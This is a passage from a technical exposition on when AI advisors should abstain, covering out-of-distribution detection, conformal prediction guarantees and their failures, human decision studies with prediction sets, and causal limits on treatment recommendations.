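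A case can also look familiar when the right answer has changed. If the grid company replaces a line with a stronger one, the readings on a sunny afternoon may look the same as before, but splitting B may no longer be necessary. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested a related problem on film ratings, with test data from a later period than the training data. The system abstained when it had few past ratings to go on. Accuracy on the remaining cases should have risen each time the system became stricter, but it fell three times, as often as when the system abstained at random. Having many past ratings is little help when people's tastes have changed. Ensemble disagreement and measures of how recent the data were reduced the number of falls to one or two.

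An input can be novel without leading to an error, and a familiar input can still lead to one, so an advisor can check for both problems. It first rejects inputs that look novel, then applies a confidence threshold to the rest. This can catch both unfamiliar cases and familiar ones that the system is likely to get wrong. COMPOSER, a hospital system that predicts sepsis, includes such a novelty check. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) supports using both checks. It found that on medical images, feature-based scores were better at detecting novel inputs, while confidence-based scores were better at detecting errors.

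*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared using one threshold with using two on a mixture of familiar and novel images. Its measure uses the best pair of thresholds, picked after the fact, so two can never do worse than one and only the size of the gain is informative. The gain was substantial when the novel images were very different from the training data, but marginal when they were similar.

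### When detection is possible at all

No detector can separate familiar and novel cases that produce the same inputs. If a calm evening and a faulty meter can produce identical readings, any label a detector gives those readings will be wrong for one of the two. The better label depends on how common faulty meters are, which the detector can't learn from training data that contains none. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that such overlap can make detection unlearnable, meaning that no algorithm is certain to approach the best possible detector in every situation, however many familiar cases it learns from.

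Even if familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, a system may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose the training days had 100, 200 and 300 megawatts of solar power, and a new day has 250. From these data, the system can't tell whether the new day is an ordinary day of a kind not yet recorded or something new. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this problem can persist with any finite amount of data.

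They also found conditions under which the problem can be solved. One is a minimum gap between familiar and novel cases. If every novel day differs from every familiar one by more than 60 megawatts, a day with 250 megawatts must be familiar if it is only 50 away from a training day. A detector that accepts everything within 60 megawatts of a training day will never accept a novel case. It will reject some familiar cases at first, but fewer as training data are added. Another sufficient condition is that familiar and novel cases don't overlap and the probability density of one of the two groups changes smoothly. In both settings, the designer can know in advance how many examples are enough only if the familiar cases lie within a region of limited size.

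These results are less discouraging than they first appear, because many real shifts are large. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style, but they also conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. A control room cannot use its training data to confirm that unfamiliar cases will differ from it by some minimum amount, because nobody has seen those cases yet.

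### Results on near and far shifts

Benchmarks divide novel images into near shifts, such as new objects that resemble the familiar ones, and far shifts, such as textures or handwritten digits. Detectors do much better on far shifts. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector built on a model that handles both images and text had an AUROC of 84.2% on NINCO, a near set, and 96.7% on textures, with ImageNet as the familiar data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 84.2% on the similar CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on handwritten digits.

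A detector with an AUROC of 84% can still miss many novel cases. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, this one also accepted 60.9% of the NINCO images and 18.2% of the textures. Suppose a control room has 1,000 cases, 10 of them novel, and its detector performs equally well. It would raise about 50 false alarms. It would catch about eight of the novel cases if they were a far shift, like the textures, but only about four if they were a near shift, like the NINCO images.

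*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the usual ImageNet benchmark labels novel datasets "near" or "far" by how hard they are to detect, not strictly by how similar they are to the training data. Some of the difference between near and far results on that benchmark therefore comes from how the labels are defined.

Rankings also change with the subject matter. Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors on photographs, medical images and images from industrial inspection. These are the average AUROCs, in per cent, for four standard scores and for PRISM, their own method, which combines features from several layers of the network:

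| Score | Photographs | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 81.5 | 57.8 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
| Energy | 70.1 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.8 | 83.5 | 95.3 | 86.5 |
| Nearest training cases | 86.0 | 75.5 | 92.5 | 84.7 |
| PRISM | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 | 93.9 |

The highest probability slightly outperforms the Mahalanobis distance on photographs but does much worse than it on medical and industrial images. On one industrial task, sorting wheat, energy scored 26%, so it usually rated novel images as more familiar than images like those in the training data. Krumpl and colleagues also found that some scores performed worse on the most extreme shifts, so stranger cases are not always easier to detect.

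Tuning a detector on examples of novel cases can make it less general. One Mahalanobis method that uses such examples to combine several layers scored 98.4% on the medical images but 54.4% on ImageNet. In *BootOOD* (2025), it scored 46.7% on near shifts from CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing. A control room that tuned its detector on past floods might miss a cyberattack. All these results come from images, so a grid operator would need to test any detector on grid data.

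### Applicability domains in chemistry and mapping

Some models predict a substance's toxicity from its molecular structure, which can make a laboratory test unnecessary. Chemical regulators have long required such models to come with a statement of where they apply. In 2004, a group of OECD countries agreed that a model for regulatory use should have a defined domain of applicability, meaning the range of chemical structures and responses for which it predicts with a given reliability. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the European Union's main chemicals law, lets a model's result replace a test only if the substance falls within the model's domain.

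The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) tells regulators to disregard a prediction if the substance is clearly outside the model's domain, unless there is a good reason to use it, for example because a laboratory test is technically impossible. If a model covers only certain classes of organic chemicals, a substance from another class is outside its domain even when all its measured properties look normal. For substances near the boundary, regulators need to look more closely at how reliable the prediction is.

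Regulators are especially cautious about predictions that a substance is harmless. Some models look for fragments of a molecule that are known to cause harm. If a model finds none, the molecule may be safe, or it may contain a harmful fragment that the model can't recognize. According to guidance from ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, the EU's rules on biocides accept model results as a sign that a hazard is present but not that it is absent.

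A model's developers can improve its measured performance by narrowing its domain, just as an advisor can lower its selective risk by reducing its coverage. A claim of high accuracy therefore means little unless it specifies the domain.

Environmental scientists face the same problem when they draw maps from scattered samples. Meyer and Pebesma cite a world map of soil worms that includes predictions for central Africa, where the researchers had no samples. They propose marking an "area of applicability" on such maps, which they calculate in four steps:

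1. Put all the inputs, such as temperature and rainfall, on a common scale.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model, so that differences in irrelevant inputs count for little.
3. Measure the distance from the new place to the most similar training sample, and divide it by the average distance between training samples. In one of their examples, 2.46 divided by 2.29 gives a dissimilarity of 1.07.
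4. Compare the result with a threshold taken from the training samples themselves.

The threshold depends on how the scientists tested the model. In cross-validation, they divide the samples into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma therefore measure each sample's distance to the nearest sample in a different group, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these distances. The area of applicability then contains places about as unfamiliar as those the model was tested on.

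In 972 simulated mapping tasks where the true values were known, the average error inside the area almost exactly matched the cross-validation error, and errors outside it were considerably larger. The threshold is partly a convention, and *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for such maps, describes a later rule by the same researchers based on the spread of the training distances.

### Why a novelty score is not an error rate

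The error estimate applies only inside the area of applicability, and it is an average over many places. Outside the area, the method shows that the tested error rate no longer applies, but it doesn't provide another. *waywiser* notes that error often rises with dissimilarity. However, using a curve fitted to that relation to estimate the error for a very unfamiliar case, such as Friday's flood, would be another extrapolation, because the curve would come from cases close enough to the data to have known answers.

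Past novel cases don't solve the problem either, because they may have nothing in common except that they differ from the training data. In the invented control room, half of the recommendations on novel cases were right, but if those cases were heatwaves and broken sensors, that success rate is no evidence about a flood. If the company collected data on enough floods to measure the advisor's accuracy on them, it could add that data to the training set, and floods would no longer be novel.

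Chow's rule therefore has no probability to use on Friday. A detector's flag justifies withholding the 94%, which is based on cases unlike this one, but it does not justify telling the operator that "split B" is probably wrong. It is more useful to tell the operator that the advisor has little evidence about this situation, and preferably why. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) points out that most detectors do not explain why they flagged a case. A distance based on named inputs can help explain a flag, because it shows how much each input contributed. On Friday, the reversed flow would contribute most, and the operator could check whether that reading was real.

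## What do conformal methods guarantee, and when do the guarantees fail?

An abstention threshold is only as reliable as the confidence figures behind it, which are often wrong. Conformal prediction, first proposed by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, offers a guarantee that holds even when those figures are wrong. It turns any model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses, such as 90%. Researchers call this rate "coverage", but it is unrelated to the share of cases that an advisor answers, so "hit rate" is a clearer name.

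The guarantee depends on past and new cases being exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Cases drawn at random from one unchanging source meet this condition.

### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the control-room advisor chooses among four actions, and the company accepts that 10% of its sets will miss the right one. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out in general form:

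1. Train the model on some of the past cases and keep 99 others, the calibration set, out of the training.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the model did not expect the right action. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that action. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.3.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. The rank is (1 − 0.1) × (99 + 1), rounded up if necessary. Suppose the 90th score is 0.65.
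4. For a new case, include every action whose score would be no higher than the cutoff. Here, that means every action to which the model gives at least 35%.

On Monday, the model gives 92% to splitting B, so the set is {B}. On Wednesday, it gives 50% to B and 48% to C, so the set is {B, C}.

If the cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the right action. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model gives low probabilities to right actions, which raises the cutoff and puts more actions in each set.

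The hit rate will not be much higher than the target either. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives an upper limit of the target plus 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration cases, provided no scores tie. With a 90% target and 99 cases, the limit is 91%.

The guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, but very small ones give useless answers. With eight cases, the rank in step 3 is nine, but there are only eight scores, so the prediction set must include every action.

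### From sets to abstention

If the prediction set contains only one action, the advisor can recommend it. If the set contains several, the advisor can list them or abstain. An empty set means that no action fits the case as well as the right actions fitted most of the calibration cases. For example, if the model gave the four actions 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%, none would reach the 35% threshold and the set would be empty. Designers often treat an empty set as a sign that the case is novel.

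An empty set is a weak sign that a case is unusual. Friday's flood produces the set {B}, not an empty set, because the model gives B 94%. Ordinary cases can also produce empty sets. Suppose a model's top answer is right 97% of the time and the target hit rate is 90%. With 99 calibration cases, at least 9% of sets must leave out the right answer, but the top answer is wrong in only 3% of cases. So in at least 6% of cases, the set leaves out a top answer that was right, and a set that leaves out the top answer is empty.

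When there are only two possible answers, empty sets may be impossible. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, predicted whether intensive-care patients with sepsis would survive their hospital stay. At a target of 90%, their system returned no empty sets for 4,187 patients at the hospital that supplied the training data, or for 10,362 patients elsewhere. It could not have returned any, because its scores depend only on the predicted probability of death. The set includes "dies" when that probability is above one value and "survives" when it is below another. If the two ranges overlap, every patient gets at least one answer and some get both. A conformal test for novelty has to score the inputs themselves, as the one in COMPOSER does.

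### Errors among single answers

When 90% of a conformal method's sets contain the right action, more than 10% of its single recommendations can still be wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain one action and 400 contain several. If the longer sets always include the right action, the 100 sets that miss it are all single recommendations, so about 17% of the 600 single recommendations are wrong.

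This happened in the sepsis study. A set containing both outcomes can't miss, so every error was a single answer. The counts below come from the results that Yang and colleagues report at the 90% setting:

| | Training hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,187 | 10,362 |
| Both outcomes listed | 1,229 (29%) | 4,004 (39%) |
| Single answers | 2,958 | 6,358 |
| Single answers that were wrong | 438 (14.8%) | 1,221 (19.2%) |
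| Errors as a share of all patients | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| "Survives" shown, and wrong | 77 of 2,200 (3.5%) | 224 of 4,509 (5.0%) |
| "Dies" shown, and wrong | 361 of 758 (48%) | 997 of 1,849 (54%) |

About half of the patients whom the system marked as likely to die survived, even though it was set to "90% confidence". The researchers had calibrated it separately for survivors and for patients who died, so that about 10% of each group would get a single, wrong prediction. But there were five times as many survivors, so their 10% came to 361 people, almost as many as the 397 deaths that the system correctly predicted. The warning was still informative, because only 16.5% of all the patients died, but a doctor who took it as 90% certain would be badly misled.

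### Guarantees on the error rate itself

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, guarantee the selective risk directly. Their method takes a trained model, a confidence score, a maximum error rate and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails. It then searches for the lowest confidence threshold that meets the maximum, using labelled cases kept out of training. At each threshold it tries, it counts the *m* recommendations shown and the *w* wrong ones among them, and solves

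Σ C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ/*k*, summing from *j* = 0 to *w*,

for *b*. The left side is the probability of seeing *w* or fewer errors if the true error rate were *b*. The solution is therefore the highest error rate that remains plausible after so few errors. Dividing δ by *k*, the number of thresholds tried, allows for the fact that one of several thresholds might look good by luck. If *b* is below the maximum, the search tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Halving the range each time, it needs about ten attempts for 1,000 cases.

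In the 1,000 replayed control-room cases, a threshold of 80% gave 50 errors in 700 recommendations, or 7%. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed maximum error rate is about 10%, so the control room that tolerates 8% bad recommendations can no longer use this threshold if it wants a guarantee. A threshold of 90% gave 20 errors in 500 recommendations, and its guaranteed maximum is about 7%. It is the only threshold in the earlier table that qualifies, and it reduces coverage from 70% to 50%.

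Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on photographs with δ at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, they set the maximum error rate at 1%. The model answered 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a stronger type of network answered only 26% of images when the maximum was 2%, and 65% when it was 10%. The measured error rate stayed within the guaranteed maximum in every test they report.

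#### Conformal risk control and language models

Conformal risk control bounds a different quantity, the share of all cases in which the advisor answers and is wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use it to decide when a language model should say that it doesn't know. With *n* calibration questions and a maximum α, the system uses the lowest threshold at which

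(wrong answers shown + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 accounts for the new question by assuming the model will get it wrong. In the control room, a threshold of 80% gives 51/1,001, or 5.1%, which is within a maximum of 6%. A threshold of 60% gives 11.1%, which is too high.

The proof requires a quantity that never rises as the threshold goes up. The number of wrong answers shown meets this condition. Selective risk, the fraction of shown answers that are wrong, does not, because a higher threshold can remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Bounding wrong answers as a fraction of all cases is therefore possible, but it is a weaker guarantee than bounding selective risk. If the advisor answers only 10% of cases, a 5% bound on all cases would allow half of its answers to be wrong.

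Language models also need a suitable confidence score, because the probability of a long answer depends heavily on its length. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues sampled ten extra answers to each question, asked the model how many agreed with its main answer, and used that count as the score. They tested this on questions about people's schedules, some with long answers, using 3,200 calibration questions and a 10% limit on wrong answers. The model answered wrongly on 8.2% of all questions and abstained on 11.7%. With a score based on the answer's probability, it had nearly the same error rate but abstained on 21.9%.

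Even here, the guarantee applied to the errors that a separate language model identified by judging whether each answer matched the reference answer. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand, and they estimate that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that users can see whether the model answered, so they need to know how often it is right when it does. Their bound on this is

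(share of right answers kept ÷ share of questions answered) × overall accuracy,

with small corrections for the size of the calibration set. In the control room, the 80% threshold keeps 650 of the 840 right recommendations and shows 700 of 1,000. The bound comes to 92.7%, barely below the 92.9% actually observed. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method guarantees only about 90% from the same data. The difference arises because the proof by Xu and colleagues uses the accuracy observed on the calibration questions as if it were the true accuracy. A lucky sample therefore inflates the bound, and it is better to treat it as an approximation. Across six sets of questions, their method was right on average in 75% of the cases it answered.

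### One calibration and many cases

The 90% guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a hospital usually calibrates once and then treats patients for months. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of calibration set matters, using images of colon tissue. The same model was calibrated many times with different sets of ten images and a target of 90%. The average hit rate was above 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the calibrations had a hit rate below 85%. With 200 images, none did.

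A simple calculation gives a figure close to the 19%. With ten images, the cutoff is the highest of the ten scores, so the hit rate is below 85% if all ten fall in the lowest 85% of possible scores. The probability of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. For the control room's 99 cases, the risk is 6% by Kladny and colleagues' formula.

A designer can guard against an unlucky calibration set by raising the cutoff, which makes the prediction sets larger. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that split conformal methods can guarantee, with high probability, a hit rate for the particular calibration set the designer has. For example, using the 95th smallest of the 99 scores as the cutoff instead of the 90th gives about a 97% chance that the true hit rate is at least 90%.

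The guarantee is also an average over new cases. Suppose 10% of the control room's cases occur during storms, and the sets contain the right action in 94% of ordinary cases but 54% of storm cases. The overall hit rate is 90%, so the guarantee holds, even though an operator working during a storm gets a set that omits the right action almost half the time.

Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the proofs. The intuition is that when inputs are continuous, no past case is identical to the new one, so there is no record of how the method performs on cases exactly like it.

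A designer can make the guarantee hold for each of several groups by naming them in advance. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) does this for each possible right answer by calibrating separately on the cases with that answer, as the sepsis study did. A control room could calibrate separately for storms, but only about ten of its 99 cases would be storms, so it would run the same risk as the hospital that calibrated on ten images. Dividing the cases into more groups leaves fewer in each.

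### When the environment changes

The storm example also shows what happens when exchangeability fails. Suppose the company calibrates in summer, when 10% of cases occur during storms, and uses the advisor in winter, when half of them do. The model, the cutoff and the hit rate within each group stay the same, but the overall hit rate falls from 90% to (94% + 54%) ÷ 2 = 74%. The operator cannot see this drop in the output.

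The hit rate can fall only slightly even after a large change. When Yang and colleagues moved their system to other hospitals, errors rose only from 10.5% to 11.8% of all patients, because the system listed both outcomes more often. Among single answers, errors rose more, from 14.8% to 19.2%. Outside the conditions of the theorem, measuring how far the hit rate has moved requires new data with known outcomes.

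Angelopoulos and colleagues include weighted and online versions of conformal prediction among the responses to such changes.

#### Weighted methods

A weighted method counts each calibration case in proportion to how much more or less common such cases have become. In winter, storms rise from 10% of cases to 50%, so each storm case counts five times. Ordinary cases fall from 90% to 50%, so each counts 0.56 times. The designer then sets the cutoff from the weighted scores, including a weight for the new case. Storm cases have higher scores, so the cutoff rises, and the overall hit rate returns to at least 90%.

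The method has three requirements:

- The relation between inputs and right answers must not have changed. If the company has replaced a power line, the old scores are wrong whatever their weights.
- The weights must be accurate. Here they follow from the share of storms, but in practice a designer may have to estimate them from dozens of inputs.
- The calibration set must contain cases like the new ones. It contains no floods, so weighting cannot help on Friday.

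Even when all three hold, about ten storm cases carry half the total weight, and the cutoff depends mainly on them. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) provides a guarantee for every shift in a family that the designer specifies in advance, so the designer doesn't need to know the new mixture. If that family includes changes in the share of storms, the guarantee holds for any such share, but it does not cover kinds of change that the designer left out.

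#### Adaptive methods

An adaptive method instead corrects itself after each case. If α is the target miss rate and α_t the rate it currently aims for, the simplest rule is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the last set missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α at 10% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.1 points. The two balance when there are nine hits for every miss, so the long-run hit rate approaches 90% whatever the environment does. The rule needs no assumption of exchangeability.

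The guarantee assumes that the system learns the right answer after each case, and soon enough to use it. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies abstention by language models when feedback is partial. The guarantee is also weak for any single case. A system that listed every action nine times out of ten and none the tenth time would satisfy it without helping anyone.

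Adaptive methods can be slow, too. At γ = 0.01, it takes 12 misses in a row to bring α_t from 10% to zero, when the set includes every action. A flood may be over by then. A larger γ speeds up the response but makes set sizes vary more from case to case. These methods work better for gradual changes with frequent feedback, such as a seasonal shift in demand, than for a single unprecedented event.

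### Do prediction sets help people decide?

The guarantees don't cover what an operator does with a set. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised experiment with 450 people. Each person identified either objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in online comments, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw conformal sets of varying size. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of set contained the correct answer, so that they would differ only in their size and how much it varied.

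The gains below are differences in average accuracy, measured in standard deviations between participants:

| Task | Accuracy of model's top answer | Average size of conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains were statistically significant. On emotions, for example, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with sets of three. When the researchers made the conformal sets larger without changing the target hit rate, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer, but they did not consistently make people faster.

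These results support varying the length of a list, but they don't show that a list is better than a single recommendation, because no group saw only the top answer. On the emotion and name tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than the people who saw lists, so they might have done better by following it.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people either no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set with a target hit rate of 95%. The top answers came with confidence figures. Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs. Four were ordinary, and the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to the other 12, which made them unlike the training data.

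Conformal sets were no better than the other displays on easy photographs, and sometimes worse. Across all ordinary photographs, participants were less accurate with conformal sets than with the model's top answers. Conformal sets had some advantage on the altered photographs, especially when the sets were small. The top answers were much less reliable there, while the conformal sets grew larger and still usually contained the right label. The theorem did not guarantee that coverage, because the altered photographs were not exchangeable with the calibration images. Participants were not willing to pay more for conformal sets than for the other displays.

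Sets can also become too long to read. Zhang and colleagues checked the hit rate on 25,000 ordinary photographs. More than half got a set with at most one label, but 1,179 got a set with more than 60. An advisor that gives a list that long is in effect abstaining, and a plain "no recommendation" would be quicker to read.

Even a short set omits how likely each answer is. Wednesday's {B, C} would look the same if the model gave B 60% and C 36%, although an operator might then reasonably choose B. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a conformal set is not well defined for this kind of reason. The operator knows how often the sets contain the right action, but needs the probability that each action in this particular set is right to weigh the consequences of choosing it.

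One response is to let people choose only from the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which some people were restricted in this way while others could choose any of 16 labels. The restricted decisions tended to be more accurate when the model was well calibrated. The same restriction would have left Friday's control-room operator with "split B" as the only option.

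## Why is advising an action harder than predicting an outcome?

The thresholds and guarantees described so far rely on past cases with known right answers. Someone can supply the right answer for a photograph by looking at it, but the right action depends on what would have happened under each alternative, and the records contain the result of only one. If a patient took drug A and recovered, nobody knows how the same patient would have done on drug B. Grid engineers can get around this by replaying a day in a simulator and trying every switch, but a hospital can't rerun a patient's illness with a different drug.

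The benefit of B over A for patients with characteristics *x* is

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(B) − *Y*(A) | X = *x*],

where *Y*(B) and *Y*(A) are the outcomes a patient would have on each drug. Each patient supplies only one of the two, so an advisor has to compare similar patients who took different drugs. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) lists two conditions for such a comparison. One is overlap, meaning that some patients of each kind took each drug. The other is the absence of hidden confounding, meaning that doctors did not choose between the drugs using information that affects the outcome but is missing from the records.

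### Overlap

Imagine that a hospital has these records of 5,000 patients:

| Age | Took A | Recovered on A | Took B | Recovered on B | Benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 1,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 90% | 10 points |
| 60 to 80 | 1,000 | 70% | 1,000 | 75% | 5 points |
| Over 80 | 1,000 | 60% | 0 | ? | ? |

Suppose the next patient is 85. One patient in five in the records was over 80, so a novelty detector would not flag this one as unusual, and a model can predict recovery on A very well. But any estimate of B's benefit is pure extrapolation. The benefit is zero if the downward trend continues, and 7.5 points if it equals the average of the other two groups. If the side effects become dangerous in old age, B is harmful. All three possibilities fit the records equally well. Without further assumptions, anywhere from 0% to 100% of patients over 80 might recover on B, so its benefit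 could be anything from −60 to +40 points, and data from another million elderly patients on A would not narrow that range.

*Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (Zhu, Mitra and Roy, 2021) proposes a model whose uncertainty grows where overlap is poor. But any estimate for the over-80s depends on the designer's assumptions about them. In simulations without overlap, *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023) found that the learned policy generally did worse when the designers assumed that the treatment's effect varied more smoothly.

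Overlap is a matter of degree. The usual definition requires a patient's probability of getting B, called the propensity, to stay between η and 1 − η for some η above zero. If 5 of the 1,000 elderly patients had taken B, the propensity would be 0.5%, and each of the five would represent 200 people. One more death among the five would lower the estimated recovery rate by 20 points. *Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve* (2025) notes that overlap is also harder to achieve for doses than for a choice between two drugs, because every dose must have been possible for every kind of patient.

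A common precaution is to give no estimate for patients whose propensity (their probability of being treated) is close to 0 or 1. Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, showed that this can reject the wrong cases and even do worse than rejecting at random. They built a dataset of handwritten digits in which half the images were nines, but only one in nine of those got the "treatment". In 10,000 images, that makes about 560 treated nines, compared with about 280 treated images for most other digits. The effect is therefore easiest to estimate for nines, but their low propensity makes them some of the first images rejected.

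Jesson and colleagues instead measure how much a model's estimates of the benefit vary across the internal weights that the data allow, and withhold the recommendation when they vary too much. This covers both an unfamiliar patient and a familiar patient with an untried treatment. In one test on infant health data, they removed all children of unmarried mothers, about half the total, from the training set. When half of the test cases were rejected, the typical error in one model's estimated benefit was 1.3 under their rule and 2.3 under both the propensity rule and random rejection. The rule still depends on the estimates disagreeing where data are missing, and an ensemble's estimates don't always disagree there.

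A refusal is more useful if the doctor can see which patients it applies to. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) presents a decision tree that sorts patients into groups and abstains on groups without overlap between treated and untreated patients. The reason for abstaining can be as simple as the patient being over 80.

If past decisions followed a fixed rule, there is no overlap at all. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies a risk score that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, see when they decide whom to release before trial. The score adds up points for factors such as past convictions and flags anyone with at least four points as at elevated risk of new violence. No one with three points ever got the flag, so the records don't show what it would have changed. Ben-Michael and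 colleagues considered every model of the outcomes that fit the data and some stated restrictions, then chose the rule with the best worst-case result across those models. Using 1,891 cases, they could safely classify more people as low-risk if new violence counted as a small enough loss, but their method kept the existing rule if the loss was large. It also left the bail recommendations unchanged, because the data were too noisy to support an improvement.

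An AI advisor can create the same problem for its successor. If doctors always follow its advice, similar patients always get the same drug, and the new records contain no comparison between drugs. Cases where the advisor abstains may restore some overlap, because doctors will choose different drugs for similar patients.

### Hidden confounding

Overlap doesn't help if doctors choose treatments using something the records omit. Frailty can serve as the hidden factor in a small example from Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*. Doctors can see at the bedside who is frail, but nobody writes it down. Higher scores are better:

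| Patients | Score if treated | Score if untreated | Share that doctors treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (half) | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| Frail (half) | 0 | 1 | 20% |

In the records, these patients look identical and half of them got the treatment, so overlap is perfect. The treated patients scored 1.6 on average, because 80% of them were robust. The next patients whom doctors decide to treat will also average 1.6, so the figure is correct as a prediction. But an advisor that took 1.6 as the value of treatment would recommend it to everyone, which would lower the average across all patients from the 1.2 that doctors achieve now to 1.0. More records of the same kind would only make the estimate of 1.6 more precise.

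Recording frailty would solve the problem in this example, but each variable the hospital adds makes overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no variables divide patients into 1,024 groups, so the hospital's 5,000 patients would average about five per group, and many groups would have no patients on at least one of the drugs.

Randomised trials prevent hidden confounding and create overlap among the people they enrol, but Jesson and colleagues point out that many would be unethical or expensive. Trials also tend to be too small to show who benefits. Liu, Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* that trials are usually designed to estimate average effects.

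A third reply is sensitivity analysis, which measures how strong the hidden confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. Gao and Yin use a number Γ that limits how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment. In the example, the odds are 1 to 1 overall and 4 to 1 for robust patients, so Γ is 4. Under that limit, the records are consistent with an average score as low as 1.0 if everyone is treated. This is below the doctors' 1.2, so the system leaves the decision to them. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* uses the same kind of limit to choose policies that hold up under the most harmful confounding the limit allows, and applies them to data from a job-training study and Head Start, a preschool programme.

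Choosing Γ is difficult. Gao and Yin suggest using expert knowledge or estimating it from data. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) describes a way to avoid committing to one value of a similar parameter. The analyst starts at 1, which means no hidden confounding, and raises the parameter until the range of possible effects includes zero. An advisor could abstain if this happens at a level that doctors consider plausible, and show the advice if only an implausibly strong hidden factor would reverse it.

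Hidden confounding also makes human judgement more valuable, because the doctor can see the factor that misleads the advisor. If the advisor abstains, the doctor is free to use that knowledge.

### Learning when to abstain from past treatments

When both conditions hold, an advisor can learn from records whom to treat and when to abstain. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, start from a family of simple policies, such as "give B below some age and A from that age on". Their method has two stages:

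1. On half of the records, find the policy with the best estimated results, say a cutoff at age 70. Keep every other policy whose results are too close to rule out, say cutoffs from 66 to 74.
2. Change each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one. A cutoff at 66 becomes "B below 66, abstain from 66 to 69, A from 70". On the other half of the records, choose the changed policy that scores highest, with a bonus for abstaining.

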